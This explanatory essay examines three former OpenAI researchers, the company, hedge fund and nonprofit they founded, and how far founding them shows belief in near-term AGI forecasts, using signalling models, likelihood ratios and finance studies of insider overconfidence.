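# Former OpenAI researchers who built companies, funds and nonprofits on their AGI timelines

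## Who left OpenAI, what did they found, and when do they expect AGI?

In April and May 2024, three researchers left OpenAI. Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence, a company whose only planned product is an AI more capable than people. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on how to control such systems, started a hedge fund called Situational Awareness. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, founded the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress. All three thought very capable AI might be close, and their organisations make most sense if that is true.

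People often treat staking a career, or other people's money, on a prediction as a kind of evidence for it. How seriously to take that evidence depends partly on what was predicted, and here the three men differ a lot. Kokotajlo and his co-authors published dates with probabilities attached, Aschenbrenner named a year and called it plausible, and the founding statement of Sutskever's company contains no date.

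### The vocabulary of the forecasts

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as skilled people. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Researchers have no agreed test for either, so two people who forecast AGI for the same date may be predicting different things. Aschenbrenner describes AGI as "models as smart as PhDs or experts that can work beside us as coworkers" in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. Kokotajlo's group uses a stricter definition. It equates AGI with "top-expert-dominating" AI, or TED-AI, which is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks.

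A timeline is a forecast of when a stated level of AI will arrive. Ideally it gives a probability for each date. The median is the date by which the forecaster sees a 50% chance that AI will have reached that level. The mode, or modal year, is the year the forecaster thinks it is most likely to arrive.

A forecaster's mode, the single year in which he thinks AGI is most likely to arrive, can differ from his median, the date by which he gives it a 50% chance of having arrived. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that in early 2025 a forecaster gives AGI a 15% chance of arriving before 2027, 20% in 2027 and 15% in 2028, and spreads the other 50% thinly over all the years after that, perhaps decades. His mode is 2027, but his median is the end of 2028. A newspaper that reported "expert predicts AGI in 2027" would misrepresent him, because he thinks there is a 65% chance that AGI will arrive after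 2027. Something similar happened to Kokotajlo.

### Three departures

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who was back in the job within days. Sutskever, a board member, had voted for the dismissal amid concerns about communication and trust, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe Superintelligence*. The same article reports that he and others thought OpenAI was neglecting safety in favour of commercial opportunities. He left in mid-May 2024 and announced the new company on 19 June with two co-founders, whom Fortune (2024) identified as Daniel Levy, a colleague from OpenAI, and Daniel Gross, a former AI executive at Apple.

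Kokotajlo, who had worked on scenario planning at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 at some risk to his equity in the company. When he left, he called for more transparency from the leading AI companies, according to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page. His complaint was about company conduct, but it is more urgent for someone who expects AGI within a few years, as Kokotajlo did. His median estimate for its arrival had been 2027 since late 2022, well before he ran a forecasting organisation.

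OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner, also in April 2024. He says it was for asking outside experts for feedback on a safety research document. OpenAI regarded this as leaking sensitive information, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*.

Whoever is right about the document, Aschenbrenner did not choose to leave OpenAI, so his departure isn't evidence of how firmly he believed in short timelines. He did choose to start a fund and what it should buy, so those decisions are better evidence. Sutskever's resignation is also hard to interpret, because he had tried and failed to remove his boss and so had reason to leave whatever he thought about the date of AGI. Of the three departures, only Kokotajlo's looks much like a voluntary sacrifice for his convictions, and those were partly about OpenAI's conduct.

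### Safe Superintelligence: a claim without a date

Safe Superintelligence opened its founding statement with "Superintelligence is within reach." The founders described a laboratory with "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". They planned to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead, and they said their business model would insulate the work from short-term commercial pressure.

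The founders said superintelligence was "within reach", which could mean three years or twenty-five. Without a clearer date or a definition of superintelligence, the forecast is hard to check, and the founders gave no probability either. Journalists supplied their own definitions. ABC News, in *OpenAI founder Sutskever sets up new AI company devoted to "safe superintelligence"*, explained the term as AI smarter than humans. Fortune placed it beyond AGI, as what machines would reach by continuing to develop after they matched people.

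This seems to be a claim about feasibility, that a small, very good team could overcome the remaining obstacles. It gives no date, so nothing that happens in 2027 or 2030 could show it to be false. The claim is still substantial, and many researchers would have denied it in 2024. But the company's founding doesn't support any particular year for AGI.

### *Situational Awareness*: AGI by 2027 is "strikingly plausible"

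Aschenbrenner released his essay series, *Situational Awareness*, on 4 June 2024, about two months after his dismissal, and launched the fund alongside it. The series' central claim, as he summarized it, is that "AGI by 2027 is strikingly plausible."

He bases it on an extrapolation he calls counting the OOMs, or orders of magnitude, each of which is a factor of ten. He estimated that the computing power used to train the best models was growing by about half an OOM a year, or roughly 3.2 times, and that better algorithms, which get more out of the same hardware, added about another half. Together that makes four OOMs over four years, the equivalent of ten thousand times more computing power. He also counted gains from "unhobbling", his word for removing the limits that keep a capable model from being useful, for example by turning a chatbot into an agent that can carry out a job.

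He compared the four years of progress from GPT-2 to GPT-4 to a preschooler becoming a smart high-schooler. He argued that if the inputs kept growing at the same rate, another jump of that size should follow by 2027, which would bring models to about the level of an expert.

Aschenbrenner's arithmetic is simple, but he assumed that the inputs would keep growing for four more years and that another ten-thousandfold increase would improve ability as much as the last one did. School ages are also an odd measure for systems that know far more than any schoolchild yet fail at things a child finds easy. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objected early on that Aschenbrenner's claims relied on assumptions that needed more scrutiny.

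Aschenbrenner argued that superintelligence would quickly follow AGI. Hundreds of millions of AGIs could do AI research, he wrote, and compress a decade of algorithmic progress, which he put at five orders of magnitude (half an order of magnitude a year), into a year or less. The most checkable version of his claim is therefore about research work, and one could at least try to test it at an AI company. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) included this version among ten takeaways, saying it is strikingly plausible that by 2027 models will be able to do the job of an AI researcher or engineer.

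"Strikingly plausible" might mean a 25% chance or a 70% chance. If 2027 ends without AGI, that would count only slightly against a forecaster who meant 25%, but more against one who meant 70%. "By 2027" is also ambiguous, since it could mean the start of that year or the end. Readers tend to drop the hedge when they repeat the claim. Kannegieter, for example, paraphrased it as saying that AGI "will arrive".

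Aschenbrenner also wrote at the top of his summary that "virtually nobody is pricing in what's coming in AI," a claim that matters more to an investor. It concerns investors' expectations, so it could be true even if AGI takes until 2035, as long as investors in 2024 had underestimated the spending on chips, data centres and electricity along the way. He expected many trillions of dollars of such spending before the end of the decade.

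### *AI 2027*: a scenario set earlier than its authors' medians

*AI 2027*, the nonprofit's first major release, came out on 3 April 2025, a year after Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI. He wrote it with the blogger Scott Alexander and the researchers Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. The forecast is a story that begins in mid-2025 and follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, almost month by month once it reaches 2027.

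In the story, OpenBrain has a "superhuman coder" in March 2027. Under the definition in *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), a technical supplement, the company must be able to run thirty times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, using only 5% of its computing budget, and each agent must finish the coding tasks of AI research thirty times faster than the company's best engineer. The agents need not come up with the research ideas. Coding at this level then speeds up AI research, and during 2027 the fictional systems go from doing most of an engineer's job to surpassing all humans at all tasks. That pace was roughly the authors' median guess, and they thought it could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster, so the year of progress could take anywhere from ten weeks to five years.

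The coding date relies on measurements of AI models' time horizons by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they would take a skilled human. In early 2025 the best horizon at 80% reliability was about 15 minutes, and Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that it was doubling every 4.5 months. At that pace it would double a little over five times by March 2027, growing by a factor of about 40 to around ten hours. The scenario, however, has AIs handling tasks that would take a person years. That requires the doublings to come faster and faster, either because long tasks stop being much harder than medium ones or because AI is already accelerating the research. The early date therefore depends mainly on the odds of a speedup, about which reasonable people can disagree. Lifland gave 45%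 to the trend speeding up even without help from automated research, 45% to steady doubling and 10% to a slowdown.

*Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, an early 2026 post from the AI Futures Project, gives Kokotajlo's median for AGI when AI 2027 was published as 2028 and Lifland's as 2031, both after 2027. For the superhuman coder, which should come before AGI, Lifland's overall median was 2030, with an 80% interval from 2026 to beyond 2050. His co-author Nikola Jurkovic estimated 2028, and three professional forecasters from the firm FutureSearch, working independently, estimated 2033.

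The timing of the *AI 2027* scenario was close to Kokotajlo's median when the writing started, Lifland recalled in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview. Kokotajlo then pushed his median out by a year, but the scenario's dates didn't change. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander explained that 2027 was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and that the date "would be annoying to change". He suggested reading the scenario as the 80th percentile of speed, faster than about four in five of the futures the team had in mind.

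Many readers of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* missed the difference between its modal year, 2027, and its later medians. Several newspapers later reported that Kokotajlo had postponed a confident prediction for 2027, when they were comparing his old mode with a new median. The group caused some of the confusion by putting the year in the title and the medians in a supplement. In November 2025 it added a note to the web edition saying that 2027 had been the modal year and that the medians were "somewhat longer". It has since revised its forecasts more than once.

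Even so, this is by far the easiest of the founding claims to check. Besides medians and intervals, it includes near-term forecasts that anyone can verify later, such as $35 billion in 2026 revenue for the leading AI company. The group also offered to pay for corrections and to bet against people who disagreed.

| Person | Venture | Legal form | Founding text | Event | Date | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
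| Ilya Sutskever | Safe Superintelligence | American company | Statement, 19 June 2024 | Superintelligence | None ("within reach") | None |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | Situational Awareness | Hedge fund | Essay series, 4 June 2024 | AGI | By 2027 | "Strikingly plausible" |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | AI Futures Project | US charity, registered as a 501(c)(3) | Scenario, 3 April 2025 | AGI | 2028 (his median) | 50% |

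The dated claims may be closer together than they look. A forecaster with a median of 2028 can easily find AGI by the end of 2027 "strikingly plausible", and *AI 2027* used the same phrase about superintelligence by the end of the decade. Lifland and Jurkovic wrote that all their forecasts, including FutureSearch's with a median in the 2030s, gave "a substantial chance" of a superhuman coder by 2027. Such phrases fit such a wide range of forecasts that Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo might have held nearly the same view in 2024, or views several years apart.

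One can ask whether each founder believes what they published, whether they are right, and whether the venture now biases what they say. A founder can stake everything they own on a forecast and still be wrong. They can also start in good faith and find, two years later, that their investors, donors or reputation have made one answer much more comfortable than the others.

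## What can a costly commitment prove about a forecast?

Sutskever, Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo could have published their forecasts without believing them. Starting an organisation takes much more effort, so it seems to be better evidence of what a person thinks. Economists have models of both kinds of evidence. The models explain fairly well when an action shows that someone is sincere, but a sincere forecaster can still be wrong, which makes the action much weaker evidence for the forecast itself.

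### Cheap talk

A statement is cheap talk if making it has the same direct consequences for the speaker whether or not he believes it. *Long Cheap Talk* (Aumann and Hart, 2003) describes it as plain conversation that binds nobody and has no direct effect on anyone's payoff. A listener can still learn something from it, and how much depends on how closely his interests match the speaker's. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, a speaker whose interests coincide with the listener's can share everything he knows and be believed, but the listener learns nothing useful when one person's gain is the other's loss.

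A founder and his investors all want the venture to succeed, but he usually wants more money than they would give him if they knew what he knows. Crawford and Sobel (1982) analysed this kind of partial conflict in *Strategic Information Transmission*. They found that the speaker always, in effect, reports only which of several ranges the truth falls in. Under some further assumptions, listeners learn more when the two sides' preferences are closer.

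An invented example shows why investors may be unable to rely on a founder's exact dates. Suppose a founder knows when AGI will arrive, while his investors think it equally likely at any moment in the next twenty years. The investors want to act on the true date, but the founder wants them to act as if AGI were coming two years sooner, because they would then invest more. If they believed his dates, he would say eight years when he knew it was ten. Investors would learn to add two years, so he would say six, and before long his exact dates would be meaningless.

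A founder can still credibly send two messages, "soon" and "late", with the dividing line at fourteen years. Investors who hear "soon" assume seven years, the middle of that range, and investors who hear "late" assume seventeen. A founder who knows that AGI is fourteen years away wants them to assume twelve, which is five years from either guess, so he doesn't mind which message he sends. He prefers "soon" if the date is any earlier and "late" if it is any later. If he wanted investors to assume a date five or more years too early, he would say "soon" whatever he knew, and they would have to ignore him.

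So even a truthful "soon" can mean any time up to fourteen years away. "Within reach", from Safe Superintelligence's founding statement, is about as imprecise. An investor who assumes that founders always want more money shouldn't read much more into it.

Few real forecasts are pure cheap talk, though. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* puts cheap talk at one end of a continuum and situations where people can withhold information but can't lie at the other. Kokotajlo's published medians are some way from the cheap-talk end, because readers can check them and think less of him if his forecasts do badly. A founder who gives no date runs much less of that risk.

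### Signals that pay for some people and not for others

A costly signal is an action that requires a sacrifice worth making only for people who hold a particular belief. The idea comes from Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973), which applied it to ability. Spence asked how employers could tell good workers from bad ones before hiring them, when they can't rely much on what applicants say.

In his example, some workers produce 1 unit of output and others produce 2. Any worker can buy education, which adds nothing to his output. It costs the less productive workers 1 per unit and the more productive ones half that, perhaps because they find studying easier. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker who studied would be left with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, so he is better off taking the wage of 1. A more productive worker would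 be left with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, so he studies. The employers' guess about who studies turns out to be right, so they have no reason to change it. The same happens with any requirement between 1 and 2 units. Below 1, the less productive workers would study too, and above 2 nobody would.

Spence also described markets where everyone studies and employers learn nothing from it. Suppose half the workers are more productive, half are less productive, and the requirement is only 0.3 units. Employers assume that anyone who falls short is less productive and pay him 1. They pay everyone else 1.5, the average output. Even a less productive worker gains by studying, since he keeps 1.5 − 0.3 = 1.2 instead of 1. All the workers therefore meet the requirement, and employers can't tell the two kinds apart.

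In Spence's model, a sacrifice shows that someone believes a forecast only if a person who doubted the forecast would not have made the same sacrifice. The size of the sacrifice doesn't settle this by itself, although people often talk as if a large enough one proves conviction.

He also noted that a signal can be good for one kind of job and useless for another, because the people who find it easy to send may have the ability needed for the first job but not the one needed for the second. This is a problem with founders, because starting a company is easier for people who like risk, enjoy attention, or can't stand having a boss. An outsider who sees someone start a company may learn more about the founder's temperament than about their AGI timeline.

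### The entry threshold

Spence's workers differ in what the signal costs them. Founders with different timelines may face the same cost and differ in what they expect to gain. Suppose a venture costs the founder K. It pays him G-soon if AGI comes early and G-late if it doesn't, and he thinks the probability of "early" is p. His expected payoff is p × G-soon + (1 − p) × G-late. If G-soon is the larger payoff and he cares only about the average result, he should go ahead when that exceeds K, which happens when

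p > (K − G-late) / (G-soon − G-late).

K covers everything he gives up, such as a salary elsewhere, equity and several years of his life. The payoffs include his new salary, his share of the company, and whatever he gets from the work and the reputation.

With K = 1, G-soon = 5 and G-late = 0.5, the founder gets back five times what he put in if AGI comes early and loses half of it otherwise. The threshold is 0.5 / 4.5, or about 11%. Someone who sees him start this venture can infer that he gives early AGI at least an 11% chance. They can't tell whether he thinks the chance is 15% or 90%, so they can't infer his median.

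If G-late rises to 1.2, the venture makes money even if AGI arrives late, and the threshold drops below zero. Anyone would start this company, even someone who thinks early AGI is impossible, so an outsider learns nothing about the founder's timeline from his decision to start it. Many AI ventures could be like this. A company can sell useful products without ever building AGI, and a fund can collect fees and a founder can draw a salary for years before anyone knows whether their forecasts were right.

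A bigger prize also makes the evidence weaker, because a long shot is worth taking when it pays enough. If G-soon is 50 and G-late is still 0.5, the threshold falls to about 1%. To conclude that a founder thinks early AGI is more likely than not, an outsider would need to see the founder commit to a much less attractive venture, such as one that returned 1.5 if AGI came early and 0.5 if it didn't, and few investors would fund that.

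K should include only what the founder himself risks. If he raises a billion dollars, his investors are risking that money, while he may be risking mostly his time. The formula also leaves out attitudes to risk. A cautious founder would want better odds than the threshold before starting, while one who enjoys gambling might accept worse.

### From a sincere founder to a correct forecast

Suppose the venture does separate believers from doubters to some extent. How much more likely does that make the forecast? One way to approach this is with the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable an observation is if a claim is true than if it is false. Nobody has measured the probabilities involved, so the ones below are invented to illustrate the method.

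If insiders who believe AGI is near have a 0.10 chance of founding a venture like this one, and insiders who don't believe it have a 0.04 chance, the likelihood ratio is 0.10 / 0.04 = 2.5. Founding the venture is then decent evidence that the founder believes his forecast.

Insiders can be wrong, however. Say that an insider has a 0.6 chance of believing AGI is near if it really is near, and a 0.4 chance of believing it if it isn't. He then founds the venture with probability

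- 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.04 = 0.076 if AGI is near
- 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.04 = 0.064 if it isn't

The likelihood ratio for the forecast being true is 0.076 / 0.064, or about 1.19. Someone who gave near-term AGI a 30% chance before hearing about the venture should now give it about 34%. Their confidence that the founder is sincere should rise much more, from 46% to 68%.

This result depends mainly on the 0.6 and 0.4, which represent how well insiders' beliefs track the truth. The table shows how the result changes when those numbers change, or when the venture becomes a better test of sincerity.

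| Chance of founding (believers / others) | Chance an insider believes (if true / if false) | Ratio for sincerity | Ratio for truth | A prior of 30% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 / 0.04 | 0.6 / 0.4 | 2.5 | 1.19 | 34% |
| 0.10 / 0.01 | 0.6 / 0.4 | 10 | 1.39 | 37% |
| 0.10 / 0 | 0.6 / 0.4 | Unlimited | 1.50 | 39% |
| 0.10 / 0.04 | 0.8 / 0.2 | 2.5 | 1.69 | 42% |
| 0.10 / 0.04 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.00 | 30% |

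With insiders this unreliable, even a sacrifice that no doubter would make raises the reader's confidence in the forecast to only 39%. Better-informed insiders would raise it more than bigger sacrifices would. If insiders' forecasts are no more accurate than a coin toss, the founder's sincerity is not evidence about when AGI will arrive, however much he gave up.

The calculation assumes that the truth of a forecast affects whether insiders start something only by affecting whether they believe it. The ratio for truth should be higher if the insiders with the best evidence are the most likely to start something, and lower if the most overconfident are.

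The model also assumes that the reader wasn't already sure of the founder's sincerity. Under the model, someone who never doubted that Kokotajlo believed in short timelines, as he had since 2022, learns nothing more about AGI from his setting up a nonprofit. His arguments may still persuade that reader, but they would be just as good from someone who had risked nothing.

A reader also can't simply multiply by the ratio again for each new founder. Three independent ratios of 1.19 would raise a prior of 30% to about 42%. But these three founders talked to many of the same people at OpenAI and watched some of the same models improve, so if they are wrong, they may well be wrong for the same reason. The number of insiders who could have founded something and didn't also matters. If the field had a hundred doubters, each with a 0.04 chance of starting a venture, about four would do so anyway,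 and newspapers would write about those four.

### Two studies of insiders' own money

Some evidence on how accurately insiders' expensive decisions reflect the truth comes from finance, where economists have studied what well-placed people did with their own money.

In *CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment* (2004), Malmendier and Tate studied the stock options held by the chief executives of 477 large American companies between 1980 and 1994. These options give an executive the right to buy his company's shares at a fixed price, usually the price on the day he received the option, and typically last ten years. If the shares rise well above that price, he can exercise the option, sell the shares and invest the money elsewhere. He has good reason to do so fairly early, because his pay and career already depend on the company and the law doesn't let him hedge by betting against its shares.

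Some executives kept their options anyway. In *Who Makes Acquisitions?*, a follow-up covering 394 of the companies, Malmendier and Tate (2007) used the label "Longholder" for anyone who at least once kept an option into its final year when the shares were already at least 40% above the exercise price. For options that executives held to expiry, the median share price was 253% above the exercise price. As a rough measure of the money involved, the shares covered by such an option package were worth about $5.5 million on average.

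If these executives had known something that other investors didn't, they should have gained by holding their options. Malmendier and Tate compared the executives' returns with what they would have earned by exercising a year earlier and putting the proceeds into the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. On average, the executives would have done slightly better with the index, although the difference could have been due to chance. Exercising two to five years early would also have beaten waiting.

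Longholders also had 65% higher odds than other chief executives of making an acquisition in a given year. Investors seemed to dislike the deals. The buyer's shares lost 0.9% on average in the three days around a Longholder's bid, compared with less than 0.3% around other chief executives' bids. Malmendier and Tate concluded that many Longholders were overconfident about what they could achieve.

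The overconfidence reading depends on ruling out other reasons to hold an option, such as a taste for risk, tax planning or procrastination. Procrastination looks unlikely, since over 68% of the Longholders had made other transactions in their personal portfolios in the two years before the option's final year. A taste for risk is harder to exclude, but it wouldn't explain why they preferred to pay for acquisitions in cash. *What Is CEO Overconfidence?* later compared the option measure with detailed assessments of executives' personalities and found that Longholders had many of the traits psychologists associate with overconfidence, including lower general ability.

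Founders may likewise keep most of their wealth and career in one project because they overrate it, which would skew a sample of founders toward the overconfident. But Malmendier and Tate measured overconfidence about a person's own abilities and company, which they distinguish from excessive optimism about outside events such as economic growth. Their work therefore applies better to the claim that a small team can build superintelligence than to a forecast about the whole field.

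Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, asked whether the people who packaged and traded mortgages saw the American housing crash coming. House prices in twenty large metropolitan areas doubled between 2000 and 2006, then fell by more than 30%. The researchers used public records to trace the homes bought and sold by 400 mid-level managers in mortgage securitisation, most of them found through the attendance list of a 2006 industry conference. For comparison, they did the same for 400 stock analysts who didn't cover housebuilders and 400 lawyers who didn't practise real estate law.

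A manager who expected a crash might have sold a house, or at least not bought another one. In 2005 the securitisation managers made about 12 purchases of second homes or more expensive replacement homes per 100 homeowners, compared with 7 for the analysts and 8 for the lawyers. After adjusting for age and for how many already owned several homes, the gap with the analysts was about 7 per 100, while the smaller gap with the lawyers could have been due to chance. During the boom years the managers were also no more likely than the other groups to sell homes without replacing them.

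Cheng and colleagues estimated that the managers' portfolios returned 4.5 percentage points less than the analysts' from 2000 to 2010, and that the timing of the managers' purchases and sales accounted for 2.7 of those points. Managers who issued and sold mortgage securities did worse than those who bought them, which counts against the theory that the sellers knew the securities were bad.

Some of the buying may have other explanations. The managers' average recorded income at the time of purchase was 37% higher during the boom than before it, compared with 16% for the analysts, so they had more to spend. Some may also have bet against housing in ways that property records don't show, although that was difficult and expensive. The homes they bought were not the subprime properties behind the worst loans, so the study can't show what they thought of those.

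Still, the simplest reading is that most of them believed in the housing market, and that being close to it didn't help them see the crash coming. This is the row with 0.5 and 0.5 in the likelihood calculation. Their behaviour was good evidence that they were sincere, but not that house prices would hold up. It was arguably better evidence of sincerity than a founder's behaviour, because they were buying homes for themselves and had no investors to impress.

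This doesn't show that insiders usually forecast no better than chance. Cheng and colleagues chose an episode already known to have ended badly, which biases the result against insiders. A study of engineers who left safe jobs for computer companies in the 1970s might make insiders look much better. The housing study does show that expertise and money at risk don't guarantee a correct forecast, but neither study provides a figure that could be applied to AI researchers.

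### The case for betting

The economist Bryan Caplan has long argued that people who make confident predictions should be willing to bet on them. He thinks it is easy to exaggerate when there is no penalty for being wrong, and that an offer to bet makes people work out what they believe. The two sides of a bet also have to agree on a date and on what would count as winning. If someone says AGI is nearly certain by 2027 but refuses favourable odds, the refusal is probably better evidence of what he believes than the prediction. Caplan has made many public bets and keeps a record of the results.

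The entry threshold shows why a bet can be more informative than a company. A person who stakes $100 to win $100 on AGI by the end of 2027 gets back $200 if it arrives and nothing if it doesn't, so K = 1, G-soon = 2, G-late = 0 and the threshold is 50%. If he would also stake $300 to win $100, the threshold is 75%. The other side can keep changing the odds until he refuses, which reveals roughly what probability he has in mind. Nobody can do this with a company, because its payoffs depend on the market, and a company can also pay its founder a salary, unlike a bet.

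The main objection is that people bet for reasons other than belief. A bet's value to someone depends on how much he needs the money in each outcome, which depends on what else he owns. An AI researcher whose savings are all in his employer's shares might think AGI by 2027 is likely and still bet against it, just as people insure a house they don't expect to burn down. A wealthy founder might be happy to lose a $1,000 bet if it got his forecast into the newspapers, and the bet would then show what he was willing to pay for publicity.

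Refusing a bet is especially weak evidence of doubt when the forecast is about AGI. Someone who expects AGI to kill everyone, or to make money pointless, has little use for winnings that arrive afterwards, even at generous odds. The usual fix is for the sceptic to pay him now and collect a larger sum later if the world carries on as before, which makes the bet partly a loan.

Caplan's side can reasonably reply that if the stakes are small compared with what both people own, insurance and attitudes to risk hardly matter, so the odds they accept should be close to their real beliefs. But small stakes also give people little reason to think hard, and someone might accept a small bet just to look brave.

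A single bet or company is mostly evidence of what a person believes. Someone who keeps winning at fair odds over a long series of settled bets is probably good at forecasting. AGI will arrive at most once, so a record like that would have to come from questions that are settled sooner, such as the 2026 revenue forecast in *AI 2027*.

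## Does founding Safe Superintelligence show that Sutskever expects superintelligence soon?

Founding Safe Superintelligence probably doesn't show, by itself, that Sutskever expects superintelligence soon. He has spent more than two years on a company that plans to build a superintelligence and nothing else, which is decent evidence that he thinks it can be done. But he kept a very valuable stake in OpenAI, other people supplied most of the money, and the company was worth tens of billions of dollars on paper before it had released anything. Researchers who expect human-level AI to take longer, or to come from a different kind of system, have started laboratories on similar terms.

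### One product and no revenue

The founders promised "no distraction by management overhead or product cycles", Fortune reported. According to GZERO Media's *What is “safe” superintelligence?*, Sutskever said he wouldn't build other products on the way to superintelligence, which meant no competitor to ChatGPT. He said that by "safe" he meant something like nuclear safety, rather than the content moderation that internet companies call "trust and safety".

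This rule is the best reason to think that the venture depends on when superintelligence arrives. OpenAI can sell chatbots and coding tools for as long as AGI takes, but a laboratory with no revenue has to reach its goal or raise more money before its funds run out. If Safe Superintelligence spent $1 billion a year (an invented figure), the $3 billion it had raised by April 2025 would last three years. Someone who expected superintelligence in 2045 would be giving up two decades of sales, which looks foolish unless he thought that investors would keep funding the company or that he could drop the rule later.

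He could reasonably have thought both. Investors kept funding the company, and nothing seems to bind it to its rule. If he can change his mind about products in year three, he gives up much less than he would under a binding rule. Sutskever has already softened it, saying that even a company heading straight for superintelligence would release it gradually, according to FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?*.

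Daniel Gross, then the company's chief executive, came closest to giving a date. In September 2024 he told Reuters that there probably wouldn't be a product for a few years, according to *OpenAI cofounder raises $1 billion for his OpenAI rival*. The only planned product was a superintelligence, so his remark implies that one probably wouldn't arrive for a few years. He didn't say when it would, and his remark is as consistent with 2045 as with 2028.

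### From $1 billion to about $8 billion

In September 2024 the company raised $1 billion at a $5 billion valuation from investors including Sequoia Capital and Andreessen Horowitz. Citing Bloomberg, Nolan (2025) wrote in *OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever’s new AI startup* that by February 2025 the company was in talks to raise money at a valuation of more than $30 billion. In April it raised another $2 billion at a $32 billion valuation, in a round led by the venture capital firm Greenoaks, which invested $500 million.

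Safe Superintelligence's valuation rose more than sixfold in seven months, though little had happened in public to explain the increase. The company had no product, and even its investors had seen only a limited amount of its research, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Sutskever raises $2 billion for AI startup with no product*. The Decoder concluded that investors were relying on the founders' reputations and on the assumption that talent and capital would eventually produce something important. An investor can assume that without having a view on how long it will take.

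The chipmaker Nvidia invested in Safe Superintelligence in July 2026. NVIDIA (2026) described the investment as substantial but gave no figure. *Nvidia Pours Billions Into Safe Superintelligence* reports that Reuters and Bloomberg, citing people familiar with the matter, put it at roughly $5 billion. The deal also gives Safe Superintelligence access to Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest computing platform. Dina (2026) reported that the company expects to have ten times as much computing power within twelve months. Sutskever said the company now had "research that is worthy of scaling up".

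These three rounds add up to $8 billion, the same total that Singh cites from The Economist in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) puts the total at $7 billion and Nvidia's part of it at about $5 billion. That leaves only $2 billion for the earlier rounds, so Globes may have missed the first one. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) cites the data firm PitchBook for a total of "more than $7 billion", which is consistent with $8 billion. About $8 billion is the better figure, but more than half of it rests on what unnamed people told reporters.

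Also, the $32 billion valuation dates from April 2025, and the companies haven't disclosed the valuation at which Nvidia invested.

Nvidia's decision to invest might still be the best outside evidence about the company's research, because Nvidia first had what it called rare access to that research. The investors of 2025 apparently had much less information. But Nvidia also sells the computers that the company will use, so it can profit from the company's spending long before anyone knows whether the research worked. According to Globes, Safe Superintelligence would probably pay the investment back by buying Nvidia's processors. Nvidia has made a similar deal with Thinking Machines Lab, which is run by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, combining an investment with at least one gigawatt of Vera Rubin systems. Google, another investor in Safe Superintelligence, has also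 supplied it with chips.

### What Sutskever kept

Sutskever testified on 11 May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and confirmed to Musk's attorney that his stake in the company was worth roughly $7 billion (Bloomberg Law, *Sutskever Says His OpenAI Stake Worth About $7 Billion*, 2026). That made him one of OpenAI's largest known individual shareholders, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. The WIRED article put the value of OpenAI's for-profit arm at $850 billion, so his share would be about 0.8%. By November OpenAI was valued at $1.25 trillion, according to thezvi's *AI #193*. His stake would be worth around $10 billion at that valuation if he has sold nothing and new shares haven't diluted his.

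So he didn't have to abandon his OpenAI fortune to start a competitor, though he may have lost some of it. According to The Next Web's *Ilya Sutskever discloses $7bn OpenAI stake during Musk-OpenAI litigation*, the court filings don't give the stake's legal form or its vesting schedule, which would show how much of his equity he had already earned when he left. The stake was presumably worth far less in 2024, when OpenAI's valuation was much lower. Even so, he could probably afford for the new company to fail.

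Sutskever's OpenAI shares protect him if AI progress is fast and somebody else builds superintelligence first. They wouldn't protect him much against slow progress, because a long delay would probably hurt OpenAI's valuation too. Owning them makes founding a small laboratory less risky for him than for a researcher with no shares in a large one, but it doesn't show when he expected superintelligence to arrive.

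Salary is even weaker evidence of his timeline, since a few million dollars a year hardly matters to someone with billions. Sutskever probably made a bigger financial sacrifice around 2015, when, according to WIRED, he turned down $6 million a year from Google to join OpenAI. That choice suggests he will give up pay for ambitious research, and it's hard to read as a bet on imminent superintelligence. Someone with that temperament might have founded Safe Superintelligence whether he expected superintelligence in five years or twenty-five.

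Sutskever's conflict with Altman gave him another reason to leave. According to Babu (2026), he testified that he had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year before the board's vote. After the removal failed, his main options were to keep working for Altman, join a competitor or start his own company. Many people would have started a company, particularly if investors were ready to give them a billion dollars.

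Sutskever's reputation is more at risk. NVIDIA credits him with contributions to AlexNet, an image-recognition system that helped start the current era of AI, and to the GPT models. His colleagues will notice if he spends $8 billion and produces nothing. But he set no deadline and promised no intermediate results, so it could be many years before anyone can say he has failed.

### The takeover offer and Gross's departure

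Meta reportedly tried to buy Safe Superintelligence in June 2025, but the company turned it down. Gross then left for Meta's superintelligence lab. Sutskever became chief executive and Daniel Levy became president, according to FutureSearch.

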